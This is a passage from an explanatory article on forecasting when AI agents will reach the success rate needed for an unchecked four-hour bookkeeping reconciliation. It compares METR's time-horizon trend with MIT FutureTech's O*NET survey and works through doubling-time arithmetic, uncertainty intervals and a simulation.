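| 90% | 26 hours | 36 hours | 51 hours | 171 hours |
| 95% | 54 hours | 76 hours | 122 hours | 615 hours |
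| 99% | 276 hours | 396 hours | 830 hours | 10,300 hours |

If the bookkeeper checks everything and 30% is enough, the choice of curve hardly matters, because Opus 4.5 had already passed all four figures in late 2025. If nobody checks and the job needs about 95%, the requirement ranges from a long working week to nearly four months of full-time work, depending on the curve. At 99%, the highest figure is 37 times the lowest.

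The curves spread apart at the 99% end because that end depends on rare failures at very short tasks. With so few failures to constrain the fit, each formula gives a different estimate. The curves agree in the middle, where METR has plenty of tasks that a given model sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

### How well is the ratio known?

The jump from 76 to 615 hours comes entirely from the ratio, and a few odd failures can change a model's ratio a lot. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. When a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the whole curve flattens, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly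 doubled to over two hours. The ratio between the two horizons dropped from about 10 to about 4.

Using one ratio for all models is therefore safer than trusting each model's own. METR tested about a dozen ways of fitting the curve by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and a single slope shared by every model predicted best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that the shared slope beats METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. With a shared slope and a correction for noisy task lengths, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 are 7 hours 51 minutes at 50% success and 1 hour 30 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5. The best single figure for the bookkeeping job at 95% is therefore 122 hours.

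*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) gives a much more pessimistic estimate. It reanalyses the data, allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. The hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Moss found that the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task was roughly a tenth of METR's figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss put it at under a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes. If that were right, the 80% row of the table would be about ten times too low.

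Thomas Kwa of METR replied that METR's curve already reflects the hard tasks, because it is fitted to every attempt at every task of a given length. Moss accepted that the post had misdescribed METR's method but stood by the model's results. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas Moss's were a tenth as long. Barry suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. METR's later tests support Barry, since reasonable alternative curves as much as doubled recent models' 80% horizons. Still, careful analysts using largely the same data have estimated 80% horizons that differ about twentyfold.

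Nguyen and Fithian found that success rates barely change with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, which adds to the difficulty. The 27-minute figure for Opus 4.5 falls within that range, so a small shift in the curve can move the point where it crosses 80% by many minutes.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord has since changed his mind about the half-life. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate fell for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. It implies that agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest and better on very long ones. At the typical Weibull setting, the bookkeeping job at 95% needs a horizon of about 307 hours instead of 54.

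The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20. He calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

The failure rate across a set of tasks can fall even if it stays constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks are fragile, with a half-life of one hour, and half are sturdy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Most of the early failures are on fragile tasks, and beyond a few hours nearly all the successes are on sturdy ones, so the overall failure rate drops. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any logistic curve with a ratio of 4 or more could come from a mix of tasks with constant half-lives. The same curve could also come from tasks whose failure rate rises. Zhao examined METR's repeated runs of the same task and found no model with a clearly falling rate. For five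 leading models, the runs suggested either that the rate rises or that human time is a loose guide to difficulty, but there wasn't enough evidence to tell which.

Experiments that lengthen a single kind of task get closer to the answer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 attempts at tasks of varying length. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step fit the results best. In the other eight, the model did almost perfectly up to a certain length, and then its success rate fell. The rate of decline depended on the task almost as much as on the model.

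The half-life formula may therefore suit a firm that has tested AI on its own reconciliations, while the logistic curve suits a job when the firm knows only its length. If the failure rate is constant, an AI that gets 98.7% of one-hour reconciliations right should get about 95% of four-hour ones right, and the firm can test the one-hour figure much sooner.

### Is 50% the wrong bar?

When METR published the result for Mythos Preview in May 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the 50% success threshold was arbitrary and low. He argued that unreliability is the main problem with generative AI, and that a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. He also disputed the idea that Mythos had become too capable for METR's test to measure, arguing that it would still fail many of the tasks at a threshold of 80% or 95%.

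METR says it can't measure 99% horizons with its current tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 and 204 days. If that pattern holds at every reliability level, a stricter reliability requirement multiplies the required horizon by a constant but doesn't change the growth rate. The pattern doesn't hold for every release, though. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but The Decoder noted that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

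METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR accepts that some work does need success rates of 98% or more, because errors in it have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

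Marcus is right that the 50% horizon greatly overstates the length of task a firm could leave unchecked. For checked work, it can understate the length of task worth giving to AI. The bookkeeping job breaks even at a 30% success rate when the check catches every error, so requiring 50% is stricter than necessary. Evidence supports METR's claim about growth up to an 80% success rate, but beyond that the claim is an assumption.

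### Converting to Epoch's index

A forecaster who prefers the Epoch Capabilities Index can convert the requirement with the rule of thumb that Naam cites, in which five ECI points double the 80% horizon:

required ECI = reference model's ECI + 5 × log₂(required 80% horizon / reference model's 80% horizon)

The 80% horizon that the bookkeeping job needs is four hours times the figure in the 95% row, divided by the figure in the 80% row. That gives 17 hours under the half-life model, 19 or 24 hours under the logistic curve with a ratio of 4 or 5, and 57 hours with the ratio for Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, so the job needs a model 11 to 19 points above it. These estimates span a narrower range than the table's 54 to 615 hours because 80% is closer to 95% than 50% is, which leaves less of the curve to guess. Anyone forecasting for a demanding job can get the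 same advantage by using the 80% trend on METR's chart, though the 80% horizons are less certain.

The rule of thumb links an average of many benchmarks to time horizons measured mostly on software tasks, and a model can be strong on one and ordinary on the other. Liu and colleagues note that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first among the models they compared, while their own method ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above it. Naam argues that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores far exceed what AI achieves on real research work.

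## How is the crossing date calculated, and how uncertain is it?

Once the requirement and the trend are in the same units, the date takes one line of arithmetic. If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, the wait is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the time each one takes:

crossing date = today + doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Getting from 40 hours to 160 takes two of them, which is 7.2 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

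If nobody checks the bookkeeper's reconciliation, the job needs a success rate of about 95%. A model would then need a horizon of 54 to 615 hours, depending on how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The best current horizon is about 40 hours, if Faisal's figure of a working week is right and refers to 50% success. Naam reproduces a similar estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, which Benjamin Todd, founder of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's capability index.

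Counting from early December 2026, the formula gives these dates:

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Crossing date at 3.6 months per doubling | Crossing date at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 hours (half-life model) | 0.4 | late January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 76 hours (logistic, ratio 4) | 0.9 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| 122 hours (logistic, ratio 5) | 1.6 | late May 2027 | November 2027 |
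| 615 hours (logistic, ratio 10.7) | 3.9 | February 2028 | March 2029 |

The earliest date is under two months away and the latest is about 28 months away, for the same four-hour job.

The formula can also give a date in the past. If the bookkeeper checks everything and 30% is enough, the required horizon is about an hour and a half, and the logarithm is negative. At 3.6 months per doubling, the calculated crossing date is about 17 months ago, in July 2025. But OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of two hours, had already passed that level in April 2025.

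"Today" in the formula should be the release date of the model that set the current horizon. If that model came out two months ago with a horizon of 40 hours, a trend that doubles every 3.6 months has already reached 59 hours, and every date in that column moves two months earlier.

### How far an error moves the date

If either horizon is wrong by a factor of k, the date moves by log₂(k) doubling times. A twofold error moves it by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster pace and seven at the slower. A tenfold error moves it by 3.3 doubling times, or about 12 months and 23 months. The hundredfold gap that Naam finds between one well-known forecast and AI's record on real work is equivalent to under seven doubling times, or about two years at the faster pace and nearly four at the slower.

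This shift is the same whether the threshold is close or far away, whereas an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion. If the true doubling time is 20% longer than the forecaster thinks, a six-month wait becomes a little over seven months, and a five-year wait becomes six years. When the threshold is about eight doublings away, a 20% error in the doubling time moves the date about as much as a threefold error in a horizon. The bookkeeping job is at most four doublings away, so its manager has more to gain from measuring the two horizons more accurately than from studying the growth rate.

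### Where the errors come from

The current horizon is the least certain point on METR's chart, because the newest models are the hardest to measure. For Claude Opus 4.6, the interval of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, which is 13 months of progress at the faster pace and more than two years at the slower one. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Going from 8 to 20 hours moves a crossing date by almost five months, even at the faster pace.

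Adding longer tasks helps reduce this uncertainty. When METR added some in January 2026, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The November update added even longer tasks, so the test can measure more capable models. But according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so the task lengths are less certain.

The doubling time is also uncertain. METR estimated it at 131 days for models released since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161. For a required horizon of 122 hours, that range gives a wait of 5.7 to 8.5 months. The choice of starting year matters more, since the wait is 4.7 months on METR's trend since 2024 and 10.4 months on its trend since 2019.

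The rate of improvement remains uncertain even with access to a company's private data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed unpublished results inside Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also concluded that the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

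For most managers, the requirement is the biggest unknown. A researcher's guess at a task's length can easily be wrong by a factor of four, which moves the date by seven months in either direction at the faster pace and by 14 months at the slower one. The choice of curve can add as many as 3.5 doublings at 95% success.

Even with perfect measurements, future models would land above or below the trend line. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its estimated horizon was more than twice as long. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would have grown by about half in that time. New models are also released at intervals, so the trend line may cross the threshold some weeks before or after any model does.

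A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, suggests how much to allow for these uncertainties over a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in mid-January what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, in case growth had sped up, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours spans 1.4 doublings, and the forecast gave a 40% chance that the result would fall outside it.

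### Why the range is longer on the late side

To estimate the crossing date, the forecaster divides the remaining gap in capability by the slope of the fitted line, which gives the time left until the crossing. Statisticians call this inverse prediction because it predicts a date from a level instead of a level from a date. The slope is itself an estimate, and dividing by it makes the range of plausible dates extend further after the estimated date than before it.

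Suppose a threshold is six doublings away and the best estimate of growth is two doublings a year. The best estimate of the wait is then three years. If growth could equally well be one or three doublings a year, the wait could be six years or two. An error of one doubling a year could therefore make the crossing three years later than estimated, or one year earlier.

Fieller's method, named after the statistician Edgar Fieller, calculates an interval that allows for this. It tests every possible date in turn. For each date t, it compares the required level with the height of the fitted line, and keeps the date if the two are close enough given the uncertainty in that height:

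(required level − height of line at t)² ≤ 3.84 × variance of the height at t

The levels are logarithms of time horizons. The value 3.84 is the square of 1.96, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval. With only a few models, the multiplier should be larger. On a chart, the interval runs from the date when the upper edge of the line's uncertainty band reaches the threshold to the date when the lower edge does. The lower edge rises more slowly, so the interval extends further after the estimated crossing date than before it. If the data are so sparse that growth might be zero, the lower edge may never reach the threshold, in which case the interval has no end date.

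The bootstrap also gives an interval for the crossing date. A computer draws a new dataset at random from the original, with repeats allowed, then refits the line and calculates the crossing date. After thousands of rounds, the middle 80% of those dates form an 80% interval, which can be lopsided. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times, resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then the models' attempts at each task. Their long-run slope was known to within about a fifth, so the interval was only slightly lopsided. It would be much more lopsided for a trend fitted to one year of releases.

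Both methods give too narrow a range if they use only the band around the fitted line. That band shows where the average trend probably lies, but a forecast is about particular models, which scatter around the average. The band on the 2025 chart came from resampling tasks and attempts, so it shows how much the trend might change with a different test, not how far future models might fall from it. It is also based on the assumptions that the trend is a straight line and that one model being above the line has no bearing on where the next one falls. In practice, a lead can last because a company that finds a better training method uses it in all its later models.

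### Treating progress as a random walk

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), a study of falling costs in 53 technologies, Doyne Farmer and François Lafond allowed for lasting departures from a trend. They modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The next year's change starts from the new value, so the cost does not tend to return to its old trend line.

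In the simplest version, the forecast's standard deviation after τ years is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of one year's shock, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ inside the square root comes from future shocks, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated drift, which pushes the forecast further off in the same direction every year. With five yearly changes, the two terms are equal five years ahead, and beyond that the drift term is larger.

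Farmer and Lafond tested the model by forecasting from past dates, using only what was known at the time, and comparing the forecasts with what then happened. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the model predicted once Farmer and Lafond allowed for each year's shock being related to the previous one. They used the method to forecast the cost of solar panels and to estimate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another by a given date. To estimate that chance, the forecaster subtracts one technology's random walk from the other's and calculates how likely the difference is to have changed sign by that date.

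A capability forecast has the same form, with the AI's horizon in place of one cost and the requirement in place of the other. If growth is g doublings a year and the threshold is n doublings away, then

chance of being above the threshold after τ years = Φ((gτ − n) / (K√(τ + τ²/m)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 50% when the fraction is zero and about 84% when it is one.

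The 122-hour requirement is 1.6 doublings away, and a doubling time of 4.5 months gives 2.67 doublings a year. Setting K to 0.7 doublings and m to three years gives a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings one year ahead, which is about what Cotra's range implies. The chance of being above the threshold is 30% after six months and 90% after a year.

Those odds overstate the certainty, because the calculation takes both 40 hours and 122 hours as exact. AI also has a much shorter record than most of the technologies in the 2016 study, and METR has changed its tasks over time, so 0.7 is more an informed guess than a measurement.

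### A simulation that includes all the errors

A forecaster can combine the four sources of error in a spreadsheet or a short program. The inputs below are for the unchecked bookkeeping job.

1. Draw a current horizon at random. The median is 40 hours, with a 95% chance of falling between 13 and 120. That range is wider than METR's for Opus 4.5 and narrower than its range for Opus 4.6.
2. Draw a required horizon. The median is 122 hours, with an 80% chance of falling between 30 and 490. This allows for timing the job only once and for not knowing which curve is right.
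3. Draw a doubling time. The median is 4.5 months, with an 80% chance of falling between 3 and 6.75, which covers nearly all of METR's published figures.
4. Move the horizon forward a month at a time. Each month, add one month's growth at the chosen pace, plus a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.2 doublings. Over a year, the shocks add up to about 0.7.
5. Record the first month in which the horizon reaches the requirement.
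6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 at least 10,000 times, and count the share of runs that have crossed by each date.

The first three draws should come from bell curves on a logarithmic scale, so that half and double the median are equally likely. The middle column of the table shows the approximate result. For the last column, the doubling time is tripled from the start in one run in five to represent a lasting slowdown.

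| Date | Chance that AI has reached the requirement | With a 20% chance of a lasting slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 18% | 18% |
| June 2027 | 46% | 42% |
| December 2027 | 72% | 65% |
| June 2028 | 87% | 79% |
| December 2028 | 94% | 86% |
| December 2029 | 99% | 93% |

There is nearly a one-in-five chance that the best current model can already do the job, which the single-date formula doesn't show. Without a slowdown, the chance that a model can do the job passes 50% around the start of July 2027 and 90% in August 2028. Allowing for a possible slowdown delays the 50% date by only about a month, but it pushes the 90% date to mid-2029. The late end of the forecast therefore depends heavily on the chance that the trend breaks, which the data provide little evidence about. Kwa and colleagues write that automating AI research could speed up the trend and that limits on computing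 power could slow it.

About two thirds of the variance in this simulation comes from the required horizon. Timing the job several times and running trials on shorter reconciliations could narrow that horizon's 80% range. If the range narrowed to a factor of two either way, the chance that AI can already do the job would fall from 18% to 8%, and the 90% date would move from August 2028 to May 2028. The firm would then be less likely to hand the job over too soon or to wait too long.

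The recipe assumes that the draws for the current horizon and the recent growth rate are independent, which isn't quite true because both estimates rest partly on the same models. If METR has overestimated the newest horizons, it has probably overestimated recent growth too, and both errors make the crossing date too early. Someone with METR's raw data can account for this by resampling the tasks in every run and recalculating both numbers from the same sample. Without that correction, the range in the table is somewhat too narrow.

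### METR's one-month forecast, then and now

METR's 2025 extrapolation to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, is a good test of the arithmetic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. Reaching 167 hours takes 7.5 doublings, which at 207 days each is 51 months. The formula therefore gives late May 2029, close to METR's central estimate of mid-2029. Starting instead from o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, gives December 2028. METR fitted a line to all the frontier models, so one strong release had less influence on its date.

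Their paper gives two slightly different ranges for the crossing date. The introduction puts it between mid-2028 and mid-2031, while the discussion gives an 80% interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030. The shorter range fits better with the rest of the paper, which describes the interval as about two years wide. It is also close to the formula's results. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two ends of the doubling-time interval, 166 and 240 days, give crossing dates of July 2028 and January 2030.

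To see which sources of error mattered, Kwa and colleagues randomly altered their data in several ways, 10,000 times each. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, changed the settings of the curve fit, and multiplied the human times by random factors. They attributed most of their uncertainty to a possible future change in the trend and to differences between the test and real work. The random alterations covered neither, so the two-year interval doesn't include them. They also had little confidence in the earlier date implied by the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, because that trend was based on only seven models.

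One month of work is 2.1 doublings above the late-2026 horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the crossing date is mid-July 2027. At 131 days per doubling it is early September 2027, and at the original seven months it is February 2028. In April 2026, when the record was 12 hours, Lee assumed a doubling every six or seven months and estimated that the horizon would reach a slightly shorter month of 160 hours in 2028.

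The simulation for the new date skips the second step because the threshold is defined as exactly 167 hours. The other inputs stay the same. The median is September 2027, and the 80% interval runs from about March 2027 to June 2028, or from six months before the median to nine months after it. Almost the whole interval falls before mid-2028, the earliest date in the 2025 forecast.

With the reported best horizon of 40 hours, the formula gives a crossing date of mid-2029 only if the doubling time lengthens to about 15 months. If the doubling time were still seven months, the best current horizon would have to be about eight hours, a fifth of the reported figure, to give the same date.

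## Why do two published trends give different dates for the same task?

METR's trend implies that AI will reach 95% success on the four-hour bookkeeping job in late May 2027. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a trend in July 2026 that puts the date around the end of 2030. The MIT researchers describe progress as a "rising tide", in which success rates on short and long tasks rise together. They contrast this with a "crashing wave", in which AI quickly goes from failing nearly all tasks of a given length to completing nearly all of them. They think METR's data look more like a crashing wave.

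### What the MIT researchers measured

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 identified 11,768 of the database's 18,786 tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. For each of these, GPT-5 wrote six realistic scenarios of about 150 words, with everything needed to do the task. A filter removed tasks that didn't work in this form, which left 11,536. The researchers then had 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answer in at most 700 words each.

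People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged the answers. They confirmed that the scenario was realistic and typical of the task, then estimated how long the task would take and rated answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They used a nine-point scale, on which 1 meant starting from scratch, 7 meant usable without edits, 8 meant average quality and 9 meant better than an average worker's. A rating of 7 or more counted as a success. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the initial data because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems.

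The July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. The median task takes 2 hours 45 minutes, and a tenth take 25 hours or more. In the second quarter of 2024, frontier models succeeded at tasks of about an hour and a half roughly 60% of the time. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on the length of the task. If that continues, success rates on most text-based tasks would reach 88 to 97% by 2030 but get close to 100% only around 2035.

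An earlier version, from April 2026, used about 17,000 ratings. It gave a slightly longer halving time of 2.4 to 3.2 years and projected 80 to 95% success by 2029. The additional ratings changed the projections only a little but affected the doubling time much more.

The pass mark matters more than the version. For models released since 2025, the July results imply that 63% of answers to a four-hour task are usable without edits, 52% are at least average in quality, and 30% are better than average.

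### A steep curve and a flat one

In the MIT survey, the log-odds of success fall by only 0.27 when a task becomes ten times longer. The MIT researchers fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data and got a fall of 1.08. METR's own average slope is steeper still, at 0.6 per doubling, or about 2.0 per tenfold increase. The MIT fit probably gives 1.08 rather than 2.0 because it uses one curve for all the models METR tested, and mixing strong and weak models flattens the curve.

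Suppose a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a four-hour task. Its chance on a 40-hour task is 43% on the MIT curve, 25% with a slope of 1.08, and 12% with METR's average slope. A model that follows the MIT curve does nearly as well on the 40-hour task as on the four-hour one, but it isn't very reliable on short tasks, with a 57% chance on a 24-minute task compared with 88% on METR's average slope.

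### Why a flat curve makes doubling time misleading

For frontier models, the MIT researchers fitted this equation:

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × (years since January 2023) − 0.308 × log₁₀(task length in minutes)

Each year adds 0.411 to the log-odds at every task length. Each tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds by 0.308 here, a slightly steeper slope than the 0.27 for all 41 models. Doubling the length therefore lowers them by 0.301 × 0.308 = 0.093, since 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The time horizon doubles in the time it takes yearly improvement to offset that drop, which is 0.093 / 0.411 = 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

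That is faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, even though the failure rate takes more than two years to halve. With the same yearly improvement, the doubling time would be 9.5 months if the slope were 1.08 and eight days if it were 0.03. A perfectly flat curve would have no horizon to double, because any improvement would lift success above 50% either at every length or at none.

The MIT researchers warn about this problem and prefer to track success rates at a fixed task length. For example, in April they estimated that frontier models of mid-2024 had a 50% success rate on three-hour tasks, but the equation in their July version gives about 58%. That difference of eight percentage points moves the 50% horizon from three hours to about 30 hours.

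Extended to December 2026, the equation gives a 50% horizon of roughly 77,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work. The 79% success rate it gives for a four-hour task is much more useful. In the MIT survey, each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by only about 0.08, while METR requires a drop of 0.25 before it treats a horizon as meaningful.

### The bookkeeping job on both trends

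The MIT equation gives the date for a four-hour task without a required horizon. The METR dates below use METR's average slope, a current horizon of 40 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months, except where a model has already passed the level.

| Required success rate | METR's trend | MIT trend |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | passed by April 2025 | before the first models in the survey |
| 50% | late 2025 | September 2023 |
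| 80% | first half of 2026 | February 2027 |
| 90% | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| 95% | late May 2027 | November 2030 |
| 99% | March 2028 | late 2034 |

On both trends, AI is already good enough for checked work, which needs 30%. The MIT trend reaches 50% more than two years before METR's does, but then falls behind. At 95%, the level for unchecked work, the MIT date is about three and a half years later than METR's, and still three years later with METR's original doubling time of seven months.

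The two trends give different dates because they imply different yearly rates of improvement on a task of fixed length. On METR's trend, the time horizon doubles 3.3 times a year, and each doubling adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success. That adds about 2.0 a year, nearly five times the 0.41 in the MIT survey. Going from 50% to 95% success requires a gain of 2.94 in log-odds, which takes about a year and a half at METR's rate and just over seven years at the MIT rate.

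The slope has little effect on the MIT date, because four hours is close to the survey's median task length. If the slope were 1.08 and everything else about the median task stayed the same, 95% success on the bookkeeping job would come about four months later. Sampling error in the yearly improvement could move the date by about seven months either way.

### Why are the results so different?

The MIT researchers consider several explanations for the difference in slope. One is that METR's suite includes tasks that take a few seconds, which nearly every recent model gets right and which could make the curve steeper. When the researchers removed the shortest tasks from METR's data, the slope fell only from 1.08 to 0.99.

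Another possibility is that workers misjudged how long the tasks take. If some tasks reported as taking ten hours really take two, and vice versa, success will seem to depend less on length than it does. The researchers simulated this by adding random errors to the reported times, assuming a true slope of 1.08. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error was a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

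That test probably makes the explanation look weaker than it is, because it treats the reported times as exact before adding errors to them. If the reports already contain errors, the true lengths vary less than the reported ones, and the usual correction is

measured slope = true slope × (variance of true log lengths / variance of reported log lengths)

Given how widely the reported times vary, a typical error of a factor of about 2.4 would be enough to reduce 1.08 to 0.27. Errors as large as those METR found in its own researchers' estimates would reduce 1.08 to about 0.5. Misjudged times could therefore account for much of the flatness, but they wouldn't explain the slow yearly improvement, because model release dates are known.

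Pooling models of different ability into one curve can also flatten it, but the MIT researchers found that the curves for individual models were not systematically steeper than the combined one.

They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation. Many of METR's tasks have a definite right answer and depend on a series of steps, so one wrong step can spoil the result. In the MIT researchers' model, the number of steps that must all go right grows with task length T as

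N = N₀ × T^γ

A model succeeds if it can get through N steps before making a fatal mistake. The slope of the curve is γ / σ, where σ measures how much the number of steps a model can manage varies from case to case. If γ is small, longer tasks have few additional steps that could ruin the result. For example, a long staff newsletter takes more time to write than a short one, but a weak paragraph doesn't spoil the rest. METR suggested that AI does almost as well on long videos as on short ones for a similar reason, because the number of steps needed to answer a question doesn't grow with the length of the video.

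The subject of the work seems to matter less. In the April version, which gave results by occupation, the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was 0.25, about the same as for everything else. For business and financial jobs it was 0.20, and the researchers couldn't rule out that task length made no difference. Personal care and service was the exception, with a slope of 0.93. Even for software work, people in the MIT survey judge whether a written answer is acceptable, while METR's agents have to produce something that passes a test.

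METR's data may also show faster yearly improvement partly because AI companies train their models heavily on tasks that a program can score, like the ones METR uses. METR acknowledges that it is hard to build such tasks without overestimating how well AI does on real work. METR's agents can also use tools and correct their mistakes as they go, while the models in the MIT survey each gave one short written answer.

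### How far to trust the MIT dates

Several features of the survey favor AI. GPT-4 screened out tasks where a language model seemed unlikely to help, and each prompt supplied all the information a worker would normally have to find. The researchers also think they may have reached more people in occupations that are easy to survey, and that these occupations may be easier to automate.

The 700-word limit may have flattened the curve. A task that takes 25 hours usually produces more than two pages of text, so the raters may often have judged only an outline of the work. A real bank reconciliation, with months of statements and a ledger, wouldn't fit in the survey.

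Other features of the survey could make progress look slower than it is. The raters saw only AI answers, so the survey doesn't show how often they would have accepted a colleague's work. If they would have rejected one human answer in ten, then 95% is a stricter standard than people meet, and AI success rates may level off before reaching it. The newest model in the survey is from August 2025, so the dates leave out everything released in the following 16 months.

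A slow average can hide sudden changes in particular jobs. If AI went from always failing to always succeeding at 100 jobs, each on a different day spread evenly over ten years, the average success rate would rise by 10 percentage points a year, even though each job changed in a day. The MIT survey can show that AI doesn't suddenly master all tasks of a certain length, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly AI will master one firm's reconciliations. Task length and release date together explain less than 2% of the variation in the survey's ratings, by a standard measure of fit.

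The bookkeeping job is office work, like much of the MIT survey, but it has a right answer and a chain of dependent steps, like METR's tasks. That makes METR's steeper curve the more natural choice, though neither trend includes this job. The firm can measure the yearly improvement itself by giving 200 past reconciliations with known answers to a current model and to one released a year earlier. If the older model gets 70% right, the newer one should get nearly 95% at METR's pace or 78% at the MIT pace, a difference the firm could easily detect with 200 jobs.

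### Does AI capability have a unit?

The same equation gives a horizon that doubles every 2.7 months and a failure rate that halves every two to three years, and either could be quoted as the speed of AI progress. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measurement can settle whether AI is improving quickly, because AI capability has no natural unit. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody knows whether one more point on an AI test is always the same amount of improvement. A student who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be strange to call the first student 50% better.

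METR's horizon does not clearly avoid the problem, even though it is measured in hours, a fixed unit. Lewis shows that the horizon is close to a rescaling of the share of METR's tasks that a model completes. Each gain of about six percentage points corresponds to one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the share appears as exponential growth in hours. Lewis suggests this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. If so, the exponential shape may reflect how people work more than how AI improves.

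Treating hours as units of capability also has odd consequences. Lewis points out that the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which more than doubled the horizon within a few months, would then be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a related weakness. To turn test scores into index points, Epoch assumes that success rises with ability along a curve of the same basic shape on every benchmark. If the shape could differ between benchmarks, the test scores would still rank the models but wouldn't determine how far apart they are.

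METR's horizon and Epoch's index both show progress speeding up in 2024, but Lewis thinks they might share a flaw, in which case their agreement may not be independent confirmation. METR's suite combines a set of tasks that take up to 30 seconds with a set of longer ones, and Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates where the two sets meet. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will seem to accelerate once models reach them. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and many of these newer benchmarks test the reasoning that newer models are trained for.

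Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it only partly fits METR's data. GPT-4's horizon was already four minutes in March 2023, well beyond the 30-second tasks, so the join between the two sets doesn't easily explain why growth has been faster since 2024 than since 2023.

One reply to Lewis is that firms pay for labor by the hour, so hours are a sensible unit for economic purposes. Lewis accepts that this helps a little, but points out that an AI that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a day's work. Lewis advises asking about concrete outcomes instead of capability in general.

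The date when a model reaches a set threshold on a defined task, such as getting 95% of a firm's reconciliations right, doesn't depend on the scale of the chart's vertical axis, because stretching or squeezing the axis moves the threshold along with the curve. The scale does affect claims that AI in general is accelerating or has become twice as capable.

Forecasting when success will cross a future threshold still requires choosing a scale, because a line that is straight on one scale curves on another. The MIT equation gives a success rate on a four-hour task of 57% in mid-2024 and 69% in the third quarter of 2025. Success reaches 95% in November 2030 if the log-odds keep rising in a straight line, but in May 2028 if the percentage itself does. For a threshold of 75%, just above the last measurement, the two methods give dates about a month apart.

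## Will the trend continue until the crossing date?

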